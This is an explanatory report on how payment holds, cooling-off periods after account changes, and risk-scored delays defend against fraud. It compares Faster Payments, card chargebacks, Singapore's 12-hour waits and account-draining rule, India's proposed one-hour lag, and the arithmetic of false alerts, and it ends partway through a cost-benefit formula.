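# Payment holds and delayed settlement as defenses against fraud

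## How a payment moves and where it can be stopped

A payment hold is a stop that a bank places on a particular payment or deposit while someone decides whether to let it through. Holds are one of several defenses that put time between an order to pay and when a loss becomes permanent. Some banks make customers wait after they add a new payee or a new phone. American banks may keep a depositor from spending the money from a check until they know more about the check. Card networks let a cardholder's bank take back money that a shop has already received, and securities markets leave a business day or two between a trade and the exchange of shares for cash. In each case, honest people give up some speed or certainty so that someone has a chance to catch a fraud or an error.

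Every payment has a payer, whose account the money leaves, and a payee, the person or business meant to receive it. Payment providers are the banks and other firms that hold accounts and carry out payment orders. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Payment Systems* (2021), a handbook for American bank examiners, breaks their work into steps. Someone initiates the payment, the provider checks who is asking, the payer authorizes the transfer, and the payer's bank confirms that the money is there. The two banks then exchange the payment details, which is called clearing. The payee can withdraw the funds at receipt, and settlement irrevocably ends the paying bank's obligation. Some payments skip steps, and the order varies. The time between receipt and settlement can be long enough for a thief to empty an account.

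### Three payments from order to finality

Suppose a payer in Britain sends £800 from her phone at eight on a Saturday evening. The transfer travels over Faster Payments, the UK's round-the-clock system. *Faster Payments System Principles* (2026), published by its operator, Pay.UK, describes the process. Her bank may first compare the name she typed with the name on the receiving account. It then checks her balance, runs any fraud checks its own policy requires (the system mandates none) and sends the order to the central infrastructure. The payee's bank confirms that the account exists and can take the credit, and accepts or rejects the payment within seconds. The payer must learn the outcome within 15 seconds. The money usually reaches the payee's account almost at once, but *How Faster Payments work*, a shorter Pay.UK guide, says it can take up to two hours and gives the end of the next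 business day as the outer limit.

Pay.UK's rules bar any recall of a payment once the order has gone to the central infrastructure. British law sets a slightly earlier cutoff for the payer. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* bar her from revoking an order after her own provider has received it, unless the provider agrees. If she dates a payment for a later day, she can cancel it until the end of the business day before.

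The two banks have not yet paid each other. Faster Payments adds up what each bank owes the rest and settles the net amounts three times each banking day, at 7 a.m., 1 p.m. and 5 p.m. according to the Bank of England's *Timetable*. The Saturday transfer therefore settles on Monday at 7 a.m., thirty-five hours after the payee could spend it. Until then, the payee's bank has in effect advanced the money. This is safe for the banks because each of them caps what it can owe and keeps cash equal to that cap in a separate account at the Bank of England. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, gives Mexico and Sweden as examples of immediate settlement and India and the UK as examples of deferred settlement in *How do fast payment systems work?* (2017). The choice makes little difference to a fraud victim, because deferring settlement between the banks does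 not stop a thief from withdrawing the money. A delay that protects the victim has to act on the order or on the payee's access to the funds.

Card purchases follow a different schedule. At checkout, the bank that issued the card (the issuer) approves the amount and sets it aside on the customer's account within seconds. The Philadelphia Fed (2013) explains that this authorization starts a series of exchanges, which ends when the money leaves the buyer's account and reaches the seller's. The seller "captures" the payment, either immediately or when the goods ship, and the card network batches it with others. Settlement usually follows one to three business days after capture, according to *How cards work* by Hello Clever, a payments company. Even after settlement, the cardholder or the issuer can dispute the purchase and seek a chargeback, a reversal through the card network.

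A check takes the longest route. In the United States, the payee deposits it at his own bank, which makes a digital image and sends it in a batch to a Federal Reserve Bank or a clearing house. That institution settles the amount between the banks and forwards the image to the payer's bank, which only then takes the money from the payer's account. The payer's bank is therefore the last to see the check, although it is best placed to spot a forged signature or an empty account. By then, federal rules on funds availability may have required the payee's bank to let him spend the deposit, and the check can still come back unpaid days later. In Britain, according to a Bank of England description of the retail systems, the paper check system worked on a three-day cycle with one settlement each business day; check images now settle at 4:30 p.m.

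Money can therefore appear in the payee's account before or after the payment becomes final. The British transfer becomes irrevocable before the payee sees the money, and it settles last. The card payment settles while it can still be reversed. A check depositor may spend money that his bank has not yet finally collected.

### Who gave the order

The transfer was a push payment, meaning the payer's bank sent it on her instruction. The card purchase and the check were pull payments, in which the request reaches the payer's bank through the payee. The distinction affects what help is available afterward. The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) notes that payment firms vet the merchants they serve and that merchant payment networks typically offer chargebacks, whereas transfers between accounts have no comparable safeguard.

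Fraud also differs in who orders the payment. In unauthorized fraud, a criminal makes the payment without the account holder's permission. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the criminal deceives the account holder into making it. *Payment Scams* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), illustrates the difference. If a scammer persuades someone to send $1,000 for fake car repairs, American law generally treats the payment as authorized and the bank owes nothing. If the scammer hacks into the account and sends the same $1,000, the payment is unauthorized and the bank may have to bear most of the loss. Criminals also often talk people into reading out a one-time passcode and then use the code themselves. This is still unauthorized fraud, because the victim did not order the payment.

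British figures show how differently the two behave. The banks' trade association, in UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), counts £703.4 million of unauthorized losses in 2025 across 3.8 million cases, and £576.4 million of APP losses across about 248,000. That works out at roughly £184 a case for unauthorized fraud and £2,320 for APP fraud. (A case is a card or account, not a person, and the totals include money that banks later recovered.)

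What a delay has to accomplish depends on who ordered the payment. If a thief ordered it, the account holder would want to stop it but does not yet know about it. A message sent to her during the delay lets her know, and she will cancel the payment. The main weakness is that the message may go to a phone the thief now controls, which is a reason to impose a wait when someone registers a new device.

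A deceived payer receives the same message and confirms. Banks told GAO that they struggle to stop victims from paying even after explaining the scam, because some victims will not believe it. A pause helps here only if, while it lasts, the pressure lifts, another person steps in, or the bank learns something about the receiving account. There is some evidence that another person helps. GAO cites a 2019 survey of Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam, in which 51 percent of victims avoided losing money when a third party intervened. The figure is rough because it comes from people describing their own cases.

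How long a deception lasts matters as much as how strong it is. UK Finance distinguishes scams in which a criminal diverts money meant for a genuine payee, such as a house deposit sent to a false solicitor's account, from scams in which the money reaches the intended payee, who is a fraudster. A name check or a phone call to the real solicitor can expose a diversion within minutes. Diversions now make up just under a quarter of APP losses, down from more than half in 2020. Losses to fraudulent payees, chiefly in investment scams, rose 35 percent in 2025 to £437 million, and victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realize what has happened. No tolerable hold lasts that long, so in these cases a hold has to work through questions or new information rather than delay alone.

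### Where the money goes, and how fast

The account that receives the proceeds of an APP fraud often belongs to a money mule, someone who lets a criminal use the account, knowingly or without understanding the purpose. In *Following the Fraud* (2025), Kathryn Westmore and Allison Owen of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, used Lloyds Bank data on £7.2 million that left the accounts of known mules over eight weeks in the summer of 2024. Nearly 28 percent of the money those accounts received had left within 15 minutes, and a further 25 percent within the hour. After 24 hours, less than 15 percent remained.

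Less than half the money is therefore still in the account if a victim calls her bank after an hour, and very little is left if she calls the next evening. Criminals move the money quickly because a mule account is useful to them only until a bank freezes it. Faster Payments carried 57 percent of the outgoing payments. Nearly a fifth were debit card purchases and about a tenth were cash withdrawals, so criminals could still get money out if banks slowed only transfers. Banks also need to watch older accounts, because about 60 percent of the mule accounts were more than a year old. The data come from one bank, which also funded the research, and cover only mules that the bank had identified, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

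Older payment systems delayed payments as a side effect of processing them in batches. CPMI's *Fast payments* (2016), a report by a committee of central banks, says that retail payments traditionally reached the payee a day or more after leaving the payer's account. In Britain, a transfer took about three days before Faster Payments arrived in 2008, according to Starling Bank's *What is Faster Payments and how does it work?*. The delay was inconvenient for people with bills due, but it also meant that a fraud victim who had second thoughts overnight might find the money still on its way. Instant payment removed the inconvenience, but also this second chance.

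It is harder to say how much fraud the change caused. Westmore and Owen report that people often cite near-instant transfers as a reason for the growth of APP fraud, and that Faster Payments carried 96 percent of APP cases in 2024. But honest payers also use the system for nearly everything. UK Finance's comparable APP figures start only in 2020, twelve years after the launch, so they cannot be used to compare fraud before and after it. The effect on recovery is more certain, because money that has left the mule's account within the hour is no longer there to return.

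### Four places for a delay

A designer can restore some of that time by adding a delay at any of four points in a payment's life. Earlier delays usually inconvenience more honest people, but they also make it easier to rescue the money because it has not yet moved.

The earliest point to stop a payment is before anyone can order it. A cooling-off period does this by imposing a fixed wait after a change to the account, such as a new payee, device or transfer limit. According to the Reserve Bank of India, banks in Singapore restrict outgoing payments for at least 12 hours after a customer activates digital banking on a new device. The wait suits unauthorized fraud well because a thief who takes over an account usually has to change something first, and the delay gives the real owner time to notice. But it also delays customers who make these changes for legitimate reasons. A customer who breaks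 her phone on the morning her rent is due, for example, may have to find another way to pay.

The next chance to stop a payment comes after the payer orders it and before the payer's bank sends the money. If the bank stops it then, there is nothing to recover. British banks already hold a small percentage of immediate transfers at this point for investigation, and the UK's 2024 rules give them more time when they suspect fraud. The Indian central bank has proposed a broader measure, a one-hour lag on most transfers by individuals and small firms above ₹10,000 (around $100), during which the payer could cancel for any reason. Transfers above that size account for about 45 percent of reported fraud cases in India but 98.5 percent of the value lost, so the threshold would exempt small payments with little loss of protection. The hour would pass before a mule could access the money, but it would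 not help a payer who spent it on the phone with the scammer.

Such a hold delays honest payers and can confuse them. A car seller will not hand over the keys until the transfer arrives, and a payer may not understand why this payment is held when last week's was not. The Reserve Bank would reduce these problems by letting customers exempt a particular payment or a trusted payee from the delay, but it concedes that a fraudster could coach a victim into using the exemption.

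The money can also wait in the receiving account. In Faster Payments, the payee's bank may accept a transfer with a code that postpones the funds to later that day, the next day or beyond, though the system limits the share of payments that a bank can treat this way. American banks do something similar when they hold deposited checks. The payee's bank can see signs of fraud that the payer's bank cannot, such as a student's account suddenly receiving large sums from strangers, so a hold here can catch payments that passed every check on the sending side. It also works when the payer still believes the payment is legitimate, because it does not need her agreement. However, the delay falls on the payee, who did not choose the timing of the payment and may be counting on it for wages or rent.

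After settlement, a payment can only be reversed. Card payments are reversed through chargebacks. For a British transfer, the receiving bank may return money it finds to be the proceeds of fraud, but only as a new payment and within one to three working days of the original. If the mule has emptied the account, there is nothing to return unless a bank bears the loss, and the Indian central bank describes recovery rates after the event as low. Of the four, reversal burdens honest payers least, because they notice no delay. The burden falls instead on honest sellers, who may ship the goods and receive payment, then lose both when a customer disputes the charge.

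## Waiting periods after adding a payee, a device or a higher limit

A cooling-off period applies whether or not anyone suspects fraud. Screening has to pick out suspicious payments, so a thief who copies the customer's habits may get through. A 12-hour wait for every new payee delays him too, however ordinary his payment looks.

Banks impose a waiting period after the account changes that a thief needs to make. A thief with a stolen password can see the balance, but he gains nothing by paying the existing payees, such as the owner's landlord and relatives, so he has to add his own. He may also need a higher transfer limit, a device that can approve payments, and a new contact number so that the bank's messages stop reaching the owner. A customer who pays the same people from the same phone every month makes none of these changes and does not have to wait.

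### An account takeover, hour by hour

Suppose a woman in Singapore receives a text message at 11 p.m. that seems to come from her bank. She follows the link and types her password and a one-time code into a fake website. A thief uses them to activate a digital security token on his phone. The token is software that approves logins and payments, so whoever holds it can act as the customer. The table compares what happens that night if her bank puts every change into effect at once with what happens under the rule that Singapore's banks now follow.

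| Time | Changes take effect at once | A new token starts a 12-hour wait |
|---|---|---|
| 11:02 p.m. | The thief activates a token on his phone. | The thief activates the token. The bank alerts the owner, and the 12 hours begin. |
| 11:05 p.m. | He replaces her phone number with his, adds a mule account as a payee and raises the transfer limit. | The bank refuses the new number and the new payee. |
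| 11:10 p.m. | He empties the account. The payment alert goes to his phone. | He can pay only the owner's existing payees. |
| 7:00 a.m. | She wakes and finds the money gone. | She wakes, reads the alert and calls the bank, which blocks his phone. Her money is still there. |
| 11:02 a.m. | | If she has missed the alert, he can now add a payee. |

At the first bank, even an alert to her old number would have given her only a few minutes to act, and she was asleep. By morning a recall is unlikely to recover much, since more than half the money in the Lloyds data left the mule accounts within an hour. At the second bank, she still has four hours left when she wakes.

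Some banks add further waits. DBS's *Cooling Period for selected digibank transactions*, a customer guide from one of Singapore's largest banks, describes a separate 12-hour wait each time a customer adds a payee, raises a transfer limit or changes an email address or phone number. If the thief waited out the first period and added his payee at 11:05 a.m., he could not send it money until 11:05 p.m., a full day after he stole the password. The owner would also receive a second set of alerts in the meantime, by text, email and push notification.

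The DBS rule blocks several ways around the waiting period. If a thief changes the phone number so that later alerts go to him, the bank keeps sending alerts and one-time codes to the old number until the 12 hours are over. A new request for a higher limit replaces the pending one and restarts the wait. Lowering a limit takes effect immediately and cancels any pending increase, so the owner can quickly undo an increase that a thief requested.

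A waiting period still fails if the alert does not reach the account holder in time. The thief chooses when the wait begins, and he may start it while she is on a long flight. If he has stolen her unlocked phone, he does not need to register a new device, and he receives the texts about his new payee. Malicious software on her phone can create the same problem. A longer wait would help the traveler but not the owner of the stolen phone, who needs an alert through some other channel.

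### Singapore's rules after the OCBC thefts

Singapore adopted the 12-hour wait after a wave of thefts much like the one above. In December 2021, customers of OCBC, another large Singaporean bank, gave away their login details on a fake website after criminals sent them text messages leading to it. Security Today's *Singapore to tighten digital banking security* gives an early count of 469 victims. On January 19, 2022, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, and the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS) announced measures for banks to introduce within two weeks. These included a delay of at least 12 hours before a new security token on a phone became active and a cooling-off period for changes to important account details.

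The package also required banks to stop putting clickable links in texts and emails to customers. The Paypers' *MAS to fight internet banking fraud with stringent measures* lists other measures, including dedicated staff for possible fraud cases and a message to the customer's existing number or email address whenever someone asks to change the customer's details. The message matters as much as the delay, because a customer who doesn't know about a change has no reason to act during the 12 hours.

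Singapore later tied the wait to liability. MAS and the country's telecommunications regulator began consulting on a Shared Responsibility Framework in October 2023, according to IMDA's *Public consultation on Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* (2023), and published the final guidelines a year later. The framework gives banks, electronic wallet providers and mobile networks a list of duties, and a firm that neglects its duties can have to bear the victim's loss. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's briefing, dates most of the duties from December 16, 2024. (A later duty covers accounts that scammers are rapidly draining, where a bank may have to hold a payment for 24 hours.)

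The framework starts a 12-hour wait when a customer activates a token or logs in on a new device. Mondaq's *Combatting payment account fraud* explains that she cannot carry out high-risk activities during this time, such as adding a payee or changing her contact information. The 2022 rule was slightly different because it delayed the token itself. Under the DBS rule, adding a payee starts a separate wait, even on a phone the customer has used for years. A thief who tricks a customer into approving a new payee on her own phone would trigger only the DBS rule.

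The liability rules cover a narrow set of thefts. In the typical case, according to Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams*, a scammer impersonates a real business or government body, the victim enters her credentials on a fake website or app, and the scammer makes a payment she did not authorize. The framework excludes thefts through malware, as well as investment and love scams, in which the victim intended to pay. A bank could therefore comply fully with the 12-hour waiting period and still have many customers lose money to scams.

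Comparing phishing losses before and after January 2022 cannot isolate the effect of the wait, because banks introduced other measures around the same time. Before OCBC introduced its wait for key account changes on January 31, it had already reduced the amount customers could send in one transfer, set payment alerts to start at one cent and added a hotline option for suspected scams. MAS and ABS's *Additional Measures to Strengthen the Security of Digital Banking* (2022) then set out a second package, with a deadline of October 31. Any fall in losses would also reflect these measures and how criminals responded. A more direct measure would be the number of new tokens, payees and limits that customers report as unauthorized during the 12-hour wait, together with the balances in those accounts.

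### The cost of an urgent first payment

The wait is little trouble for customers who can plan ahead, because it starts when they add the payee. A customer who has to pay a moving company on Friday can add its account on Wednesday and notice no delay. DBS advises its customers to make such changes at least a day in advance.

In an emergency, a customer cannot add the payee in advance. If a pipe bursts at noon and the plumber wants a bank transfer, a customer facing a 12-hour wait cannot pay him until midnight, even if she adds him at once. He may agree to wait or to take a card. A landlord with several applicants for a flat may give it to whoever can pay the deposit first. The wait is hardest on people who have just moved, changed jobs or lost a phone, since they have many first payments to make and the fewest other ways to pay. If a customer loses her phone number along with her phone, DBS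 also keeps sending one-time codes to the old number for 12 hours.

DBS customers can still make transfers within their existing limit while an increase is pending, and anyone who needs to send more immediately can do so in person at a branch. The branch visit replaces the 12-hour wait as a safeguard, because a remote thief cannot present the customer's identity card at the counter. This option doesn't help when branches are closed or when the customer cannot travel. It also does little to protect a customer who is following a scammer's instructions, unless the cashier asks questions that expose the scam.

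### India's one-hour proposal

The Reserve Bank of India, by contrast, says its existing security rules have made account takeovers negligible, and that in most of the remaining fraud victims make the payment themselves. Its April 2026 discussion paper gives no breakdown of cases to support this. If the bank is right, a waiting period after adding a new device would protect few people in India. Reports of digital payment fraud rose from 260,000 in 2021 to 2.8 million in 2025, and the amount involved rose from ₹5.5 billion to ₹229 billion. Most of the increase came before 2025. The amount grew by less than 1 percent that year.

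The paper therefore proposed to delay the payments themselves, whether or not the customer had changed anything. China had introduced a similar delay in 2016, of 24 hours, but only for transfers made at cash machines. The Indian delay would last one hour and apply to transfers above ₹10,000. During that hour, the payer's bank would provisionally debit her account, and she could still cancel. If the payment looked unusual, the bank would also tell her why and ask her to confirm it, and would carry it out if she did.

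The Reserve Bank argues mainly that an hour's pause might break the hold of fraudsters, who create urgency and keep up the pressure so that the victim has no chance to think. It also cites the "golden hour", the period just after a fraudulent payment when the money is easiest to save. The lag would not apply to merchant purchases, recurring payments or checks. Customers could also exempt ("whitelist") an individual payment or a regular payee.

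Moneylife's *RBI’s Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards* and Outlook Business' *RBI Proposes 1-Hour Delay for Transactions Above ₹10,000 to Fight Digital Fraud* describe the delay as applying only to transfers to new payees. The RBI's paper contains no such limit. A transfer to a brother the customer had paid every month for years would also wait an hour, unless she had whitelisted him. In practice, the difference might have shrunk as customers whitelisted the people they pay regularly.

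Whitelisting was also the weakest part of the proposal. The Reserve Bank recognized that a scammer could coach a victim into whitelisting him, but it proposed no wait before the exemption took effect, so she could pay him a minute later. In the same paper, it suggested that older and disabled customers name a trusted person to approve large transfers, and that they wait 24 hours before replacing that person or leaving the scheme. A similar wait on whitelisting would have made the exemption much harder to abuse, and customers would have had to wait only once for each regular payee.

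### The objections

Rediff's *RBI UPI Delay Plan Gets Banker Backing* (2026) found many bankers willing to accept some friction from the one-hour lag, though they preferred a threshold of ₹25,000 or more. They worried about the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the instant payment system that carries most of India's digital payments. Its software passes each payment on within seconds, so holding payments for an hour would require new storage, a way to cancel, and staff or systems to contact payers. One view among the bankers was that a 20 to 30 percent cut in fraud would still make the change worthwhile, because banks expect to have to compensate victims. On the 2025 figures, that reduction would be ₹46 billion to ₹69 billion a year.

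The lag would probably delay thousands of honest payments for each fraudulent one. About 2 percent of UPI payments exceed ₹10,000, according to Outlook Business' *Banks pitch yes/no alert for risky UPI payments to fight frauds*, which draws on reporting by *The Economic Times*. UPI handles 23.66 billion payments a month, so 2 percent is about 470 million. Reported frauds above the threshold come to roughly 105,000 a month across all digital payments. The comparison is crude, because the 470 million include purchases from merchants, which the lag would skip, and many victims never report a fraud. The lag would also delay payments to some small shopkeepers, because they use payment codes linked to personal savings accounts and the system would treat their customers' purchases as transfers between individuals.

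The banks instead suggested a prompt to confirm the payment, which would appear only when there were warning signs, such as a transfer at 2 a.m., a first payment to someone or a payment to a newly opened account. If the customer answered "yes", the payment would go through within seconds. If she answered "no", it would be canceled, and if she didn't answer, it would go through after an hour. Nearly all honest payers would avoid the delay, but so would the victims the Reserve Bank wanted to protect, since a victim who believes the scammer will answer "yes". She would have to decide while still under pressure, whereas the lag would have let her change her mind afterward.

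The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, objected that a delay would not stop investment fraud. Rajesh Bansal, a former head of the Reserve Bank's innovation unit, makes the same argument in *Don’t Build Speed Bumps on India’s Digital Expressway* (2026). He points out that victims may spend days or weeks under a scammer's influence and pay several times. In a "digital arrest", for example, criminals pose as police and convince the victim that she is in custody and must stay on a video call. Delaying one transfer by an hour will not make her realize that she is being deceived.

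The objection also applies to Singapore's 12-hour wait. A man who believes he is in an online relationship adds his supposed partner as a payee, waits overnight and sends the first payment in the morning, still believing in the relationship. He can then pay the same account for months without another wait. The scammer, who knows the rule, can also tell him to add the account a day before the money is due. In an investment scam, the first payment may be a small test, in which case the wait delays that payment but not the larger ones that follow.

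A fixed delay saves a victim's money only if she discovers the fraud before the delay ends. If she discovers it three hours after ordering the payment, a one-hour delay means the mule has had the money for two hours instead of three, and most of it is probably gone either way. A much longer delay would protect a few more victims but would make every honest payer wait just as long.

A fixed wait can still help some deceived payers. A scammer posing as the bank's security team, who tells a customer to move her savings "before the hackers get them", has to keep her frightened for 12 hours if the receiving account is new. In that time she may sleep, talk to her family or call the bank. Long scams can also trigger the wait more than once. When a bank freezes a mule account, the criminals have to give the victim a new one, and adding it starts another 12 hours and sends another alert.

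Bansal would rather have banks check new account holders more carefully, share a live register of accounts known to be fraudulent and pay penalties when poor checks let mules open accounts. These measures work better against long scams because they do not rely on the victim having doubts. But he goes too far in calling the speed of payment irrelevant once a fraudulent account exists. Banks find many mule accounts only after someone reports a theft, and how much they can then save depends on how quickly the money moved.

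### What the Reserve Bank decided

Comments on the paper closed on May 8, 2026, and the Reserve Bank published draft rules on November 23, with comments open until December 14. Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026) reports that the draft omits the one-hour lag and a proposed limit on incoming credits. The draft would let customers set their own controls instead of imposing a delay on everyone. They could cap the amount per payment, per payee or per day, and turn off a payment channel entirely or during certain hours. A "stop switch" would block all new payments attempted by the customer or anyone with access to her account.

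Mithun MK's *Banks must offer 'Stop Switch', trusted-person check to curb payment fraud* gives July 1, 2027 as the proposed start date for these controls. They have an advantage over the lag because a customer who never sends large sums can set a low cap and lose nothing. But she has to set it before a scammer calls, and the people who most need protection probably aren't the ones who expect to be deceived.

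The April paper would have required a trusted person to approve transfers above ₹50,000 by customers aged 70 and over and by disabled customers. The November draft keeps the trusted person but makes the arrangement voluntary, opens it to everyone and lets customers choose the amount. According to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026), the trusted person has an hour to approve a transfer, and the bank cancels it if they do not respond. This is a stronger default than the one in the banks' prompt, under which the payment would go through without a response. But the arrangement does not apply to UPI, and a senior banker quoted by Rediff put UPI's share of transactions at nearly 90 percent.

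The draft still allows a cooling-off period like Singapore's. A customer who has turned off a payment channel or used the stop switch must prove her identity at least as strongly to turn payments back on as she did to stop them, and her bank may make her wait before they resume.

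## Choosing which outgoing payments to hold

A bank that does not delay every payment has to decide which ones to hold. It can use a fixed threshold, such as a daily limit on the amount leaving an account, or a risk score, which a statistical model calculates for each payment from what the bank knows about the payer, the payee and the transfer. Both honest customers and thieves can look up a fixed threshold and plan around it. A risk score uses more information and is harder to evade, but customers cannot predict it and bank staff may struggle to explain it.

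### Singapore's rule for draining accounts

Singapore's seven major retail banks have applied a fixed threshold since October 15, 2025. It developed from the Shared Responsibility Framework's duty on rapidly drained accounts, which MAS and IMDA (2024) added because phishing victims could lose most of their savings before they noticed. The banks also apply the safeguard to transfers that customers make themselves.

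*Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (Association of Banks in Singapore, 2025) describes a rule for current and savings accounts with at least S$50,000, a little under US$40,000. If a digital transfer would bring total withdrawals over 24 hours to more than half the balance, the bank holds the transfer for 24 hours or rejects it. The bank then treats later transfers from the account the same way.

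A running total catches thefts that are split into smaller transfers. Suppose a thief gets into an account holding S$80,000 and sends S$15,000 every five minutes. The first two transfers go through because they total S$30,000, or 37.5 percent of the original balance. The third would bring the total to S$45,000, or 56 percent, so the bank stops it, and S$50,000 stays in the account. If the bank had checked each transfer separately and stopped only those above S$40,000, the thief could have taken S$75,000 in five transfers.

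The bank notifies the customer in its app or on its website, and she can cancel the transfer during the 24 hours. If she does nothing, the money goes out. A customer with an urgent payment can verify it at a branch, at a cash machine or by phone, depending on the bank. If the payment is rejected, she has to verify it and order it again.

The rule exempts standing instructions, recurring direct debits, and bills from organizations that the bank recognizes as billers. These organizations can include government agencies, according to Fintech News Singapore. The rule also does not cover cash withdrawals or branch transactions.

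Customers cannot approve a transfer or a payee in advance, for safety reasons, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025). A scammer could coach a victim through an advance approval, as he could through India's proposed whitelist. Even a transfer to the customer's own account at another bank may have to wait. Ong-Ang and Chew (2025), in *Joint Association Of Banks In Singapore- Monetary Authority Of Singapore Response*, told newspaper readers who had complained about this that banks cannot check who owns an account at another bank, and that scammers have moved money between a victim's own accounts before taking it.

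Anyone who reads the rule can find gaps in it. A thief could take exactly half of the S$80,000 on the first day. A day later the account holds S$40,000, which is below the S$50,000 minimum, so the rule no longer protects it. In Singapore Law Watch's *Scam fraud claims against digital banks in Spore on the rise*, the co-founder of a financial education company says he will keep his own transfers under the threshold too, spreading them over a few days if he has to. But a thief who splits the withdrawals has to go unnoticed for a day, while half the money remains in the account.

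The S$50,000 minimum also leaves out people with smaller savings, for whom a theft may be harder to bear. The banks argue that a lower minimum could produce too many false alerts, and they rely on other fraud checks for those accounts. Even at the present level, the rule treats a home buyer's deposit like a theft of the same size. Gan Kim Yong (2026), deputy prime minister and chair of MAS, acknowledged in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* that the rule had inconvenienced some legitimate customers.

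### Scoring each payment

A risk score combines several signs to help distinguish the home buyer from the victim. UK Finance gave an example in an undated paper to the British Treasury, apparently from 2022. The payment takes most of the customer's savings, the payee's bank does not take part in the name-checking service, and the money goes to a type of destination with a growing number of fraud reports. Many honest payments show one of these signs. UK Finance thought such high-risk payments would commonly make up less than 1 to 3 percent of the total.

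A model does the same with more signs and weights each to produce a score. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, and a model trained on the simulated payments. The model uses how the amount compares with the payer's average, whether the payee and the device are new, how old the payee's account is, how many payments that account has received, and whether other banks have linked it to fraud. The bank picks a cutoff and holds payments that score above it.

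Three measures describe how well such a trigger works. The detection rate is the share of frauds it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of honest payments it flags. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are actually fraud. *SecureBank* (2025), a proposed security design for banks, reports a test on 56,962 transactions, of which 99 were fraudulent. The model flagged 107 transactions, and 76 of them were frauds, so its detection rate was 77 percent (76 of 99) and its precision was 71 percent (76 of 107). The other 31 flagged transactions were honest, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent (31 of 56,863).

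The false-positive rate (the share of honest payments that are held) mostly affects a bank's customers, while precision (the share of held payments that are fraudulent) mostly affects its fraud staff. Because honest payments vastly outnumber frauds, a model with a low false-positive rate can still have low precision.

### Why most alerts are honest payments

UK Finance told the Treasury that about 1 in 10,188 Faster Payments in 2021 was an APP scam, and that banks' systems raised alerts on 0.04 to 0.2 percent of payments. That is about 10 scams and 40 to 200 alerts per 100,000 payments. Even if the banks had flagged every scam, at least 75 percent of alerts would have been for legitimate payments at the lower alert rate, and at least 95 percent at the higher rate.

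These 10 scams are only the ones that succeeded. UK Finance did not collect figures on the scams that banks prevented, each of which was a correct alert. With 40 alerts per 100,000 payments, most alerts would have been correct if banks had flagged all 10 successful scams and stopped more than 10 others. With 200 alerts, banks would have had to stop more than 90 others. The calculation is therefore much more reliable for banks that raise many alerts.

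UK Finance also mistakenly understated how many customers longer holds would affect. It assumed that a tenth of alerts might lead to a delay beyond the legal limit at the time, and put this at between 1 in 1,367,092 and 1 in 6,835,461 payments. But if 0.04 to 0.2 percent of payments trigger alerts, a tenth of those alerts would be 1 payment in 5,000 to 25,000, about 273 times UK Finance's figure.

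The base rate has probably fallen since. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Britain's payments regulator commissioned, estimates that APP scams fell from 23,300 a month to 20,400 after the country's reimbursement rules took effect in October 2024. The number of Faster Payments grew by 12 percent in the first year of those rules. Precision is harder to achieve when there are fewer scams among more payments, even if the models are as good as before.

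The same arithmetic explains why published test results can mislead. About 1 in 575 transactions in the *SecureBank* test was fraudulent. If the model kept its detection and false-positive rates on payments where only 1 in 10,188 is a scam, it would flag about 62 of every 100,000 payments, and 7 or 8 of those would be scams, so its precision would drop from 71 percent to about 12 percent. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) reports 86 percent precision, but on data in which 3.4 percent of transactions were fraudulent. Under the same assumptions, its model's precision would fall below 2 percent, and the model would still miss 72 percent of the fraud.

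### What recent figures show

Banks rarely publish the precision of their models. Frontier Economics asked British payment firms about the effects of their fraud controls, but the firms gave no comparable data on how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate. One firm said it had held more payments after the new rules and that its controls had since caught fewer legitimate ones. In Singapore, Gan said only that a "substantial number" of flagged transactions turn out to be legitimate.

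In most of the available figures, between 1 in 20 and 1 in 6 alerts are correct. The best result comes from a trial that Pay.UK ran with Visa and two fraud-detection firms. *Pay.UK’s Fraud Detection Pilot Exceeds Expectations, Detecting Over £112m Worth of Fraud* (2024) reports a 40 percent improvement in detection at a "5:1 false positive rate", which in the industry means five false alerts for each correct one, a precision of about 17 percent.

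In the Brazilian simulation, about 6 percent of alerts concerned a victim's payment, although the model flagged or blocked 88 percent of the money at risk. Some of the other alerts concerned mules passing on stolen money, so the share involving any kind of fraud was higher. Zeimarani and colleagues warn that there is no public data on real banks' models with which to compare theirs.

In a joint operation in September and October 2026, Singapore's police and four banks sent more than 27,000 text messages to over 15,000 customers and disrupted more than 900 scam attempts, according to AsiaOne's *Over 900 scam attempts disrupted by police, banks* (2026). That is about one disrupted attempt for every 17 customers warned. This ratio is a crude measure and probably understates how often the warnings were right, since a victim who ignored one would not count as a disrupted attempt.

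Better information about the payee can improve precision more than a better model can. When Zeimarani and colleagues withheld the receiving accounts' payment history from their model, the precision of its alerts fell from 6.3 to 2.8 percent, and the share of victims' money that it flagged or blocked fell from 88 to 43 percent. Yet without that history the model scored higher on a standard accuracy measure, the chance that it ranks a random fraud above a random legitimate payment. That measure covers all payments, while a bank acts only on the few with the highest scores.

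Singapore wants its banks to pool information for this reason. *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks* (Zaidi, 2026) reports that MAS will begin a study for such a system in early 2027. Sharing only confirmed frauds would be of limited help, because in the test data of *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces*, 78 percent of the transactions by fraud rings took place before any bank had confirmed that the ring existed. A shared system would therefore also have to pass on suspicions, some of which would be wrong.

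### When a hold pays

A trigger that is wrong nine times out of ten may still be worth using, because a theft can cost far more than a delay. A hold pays if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D* + *R*

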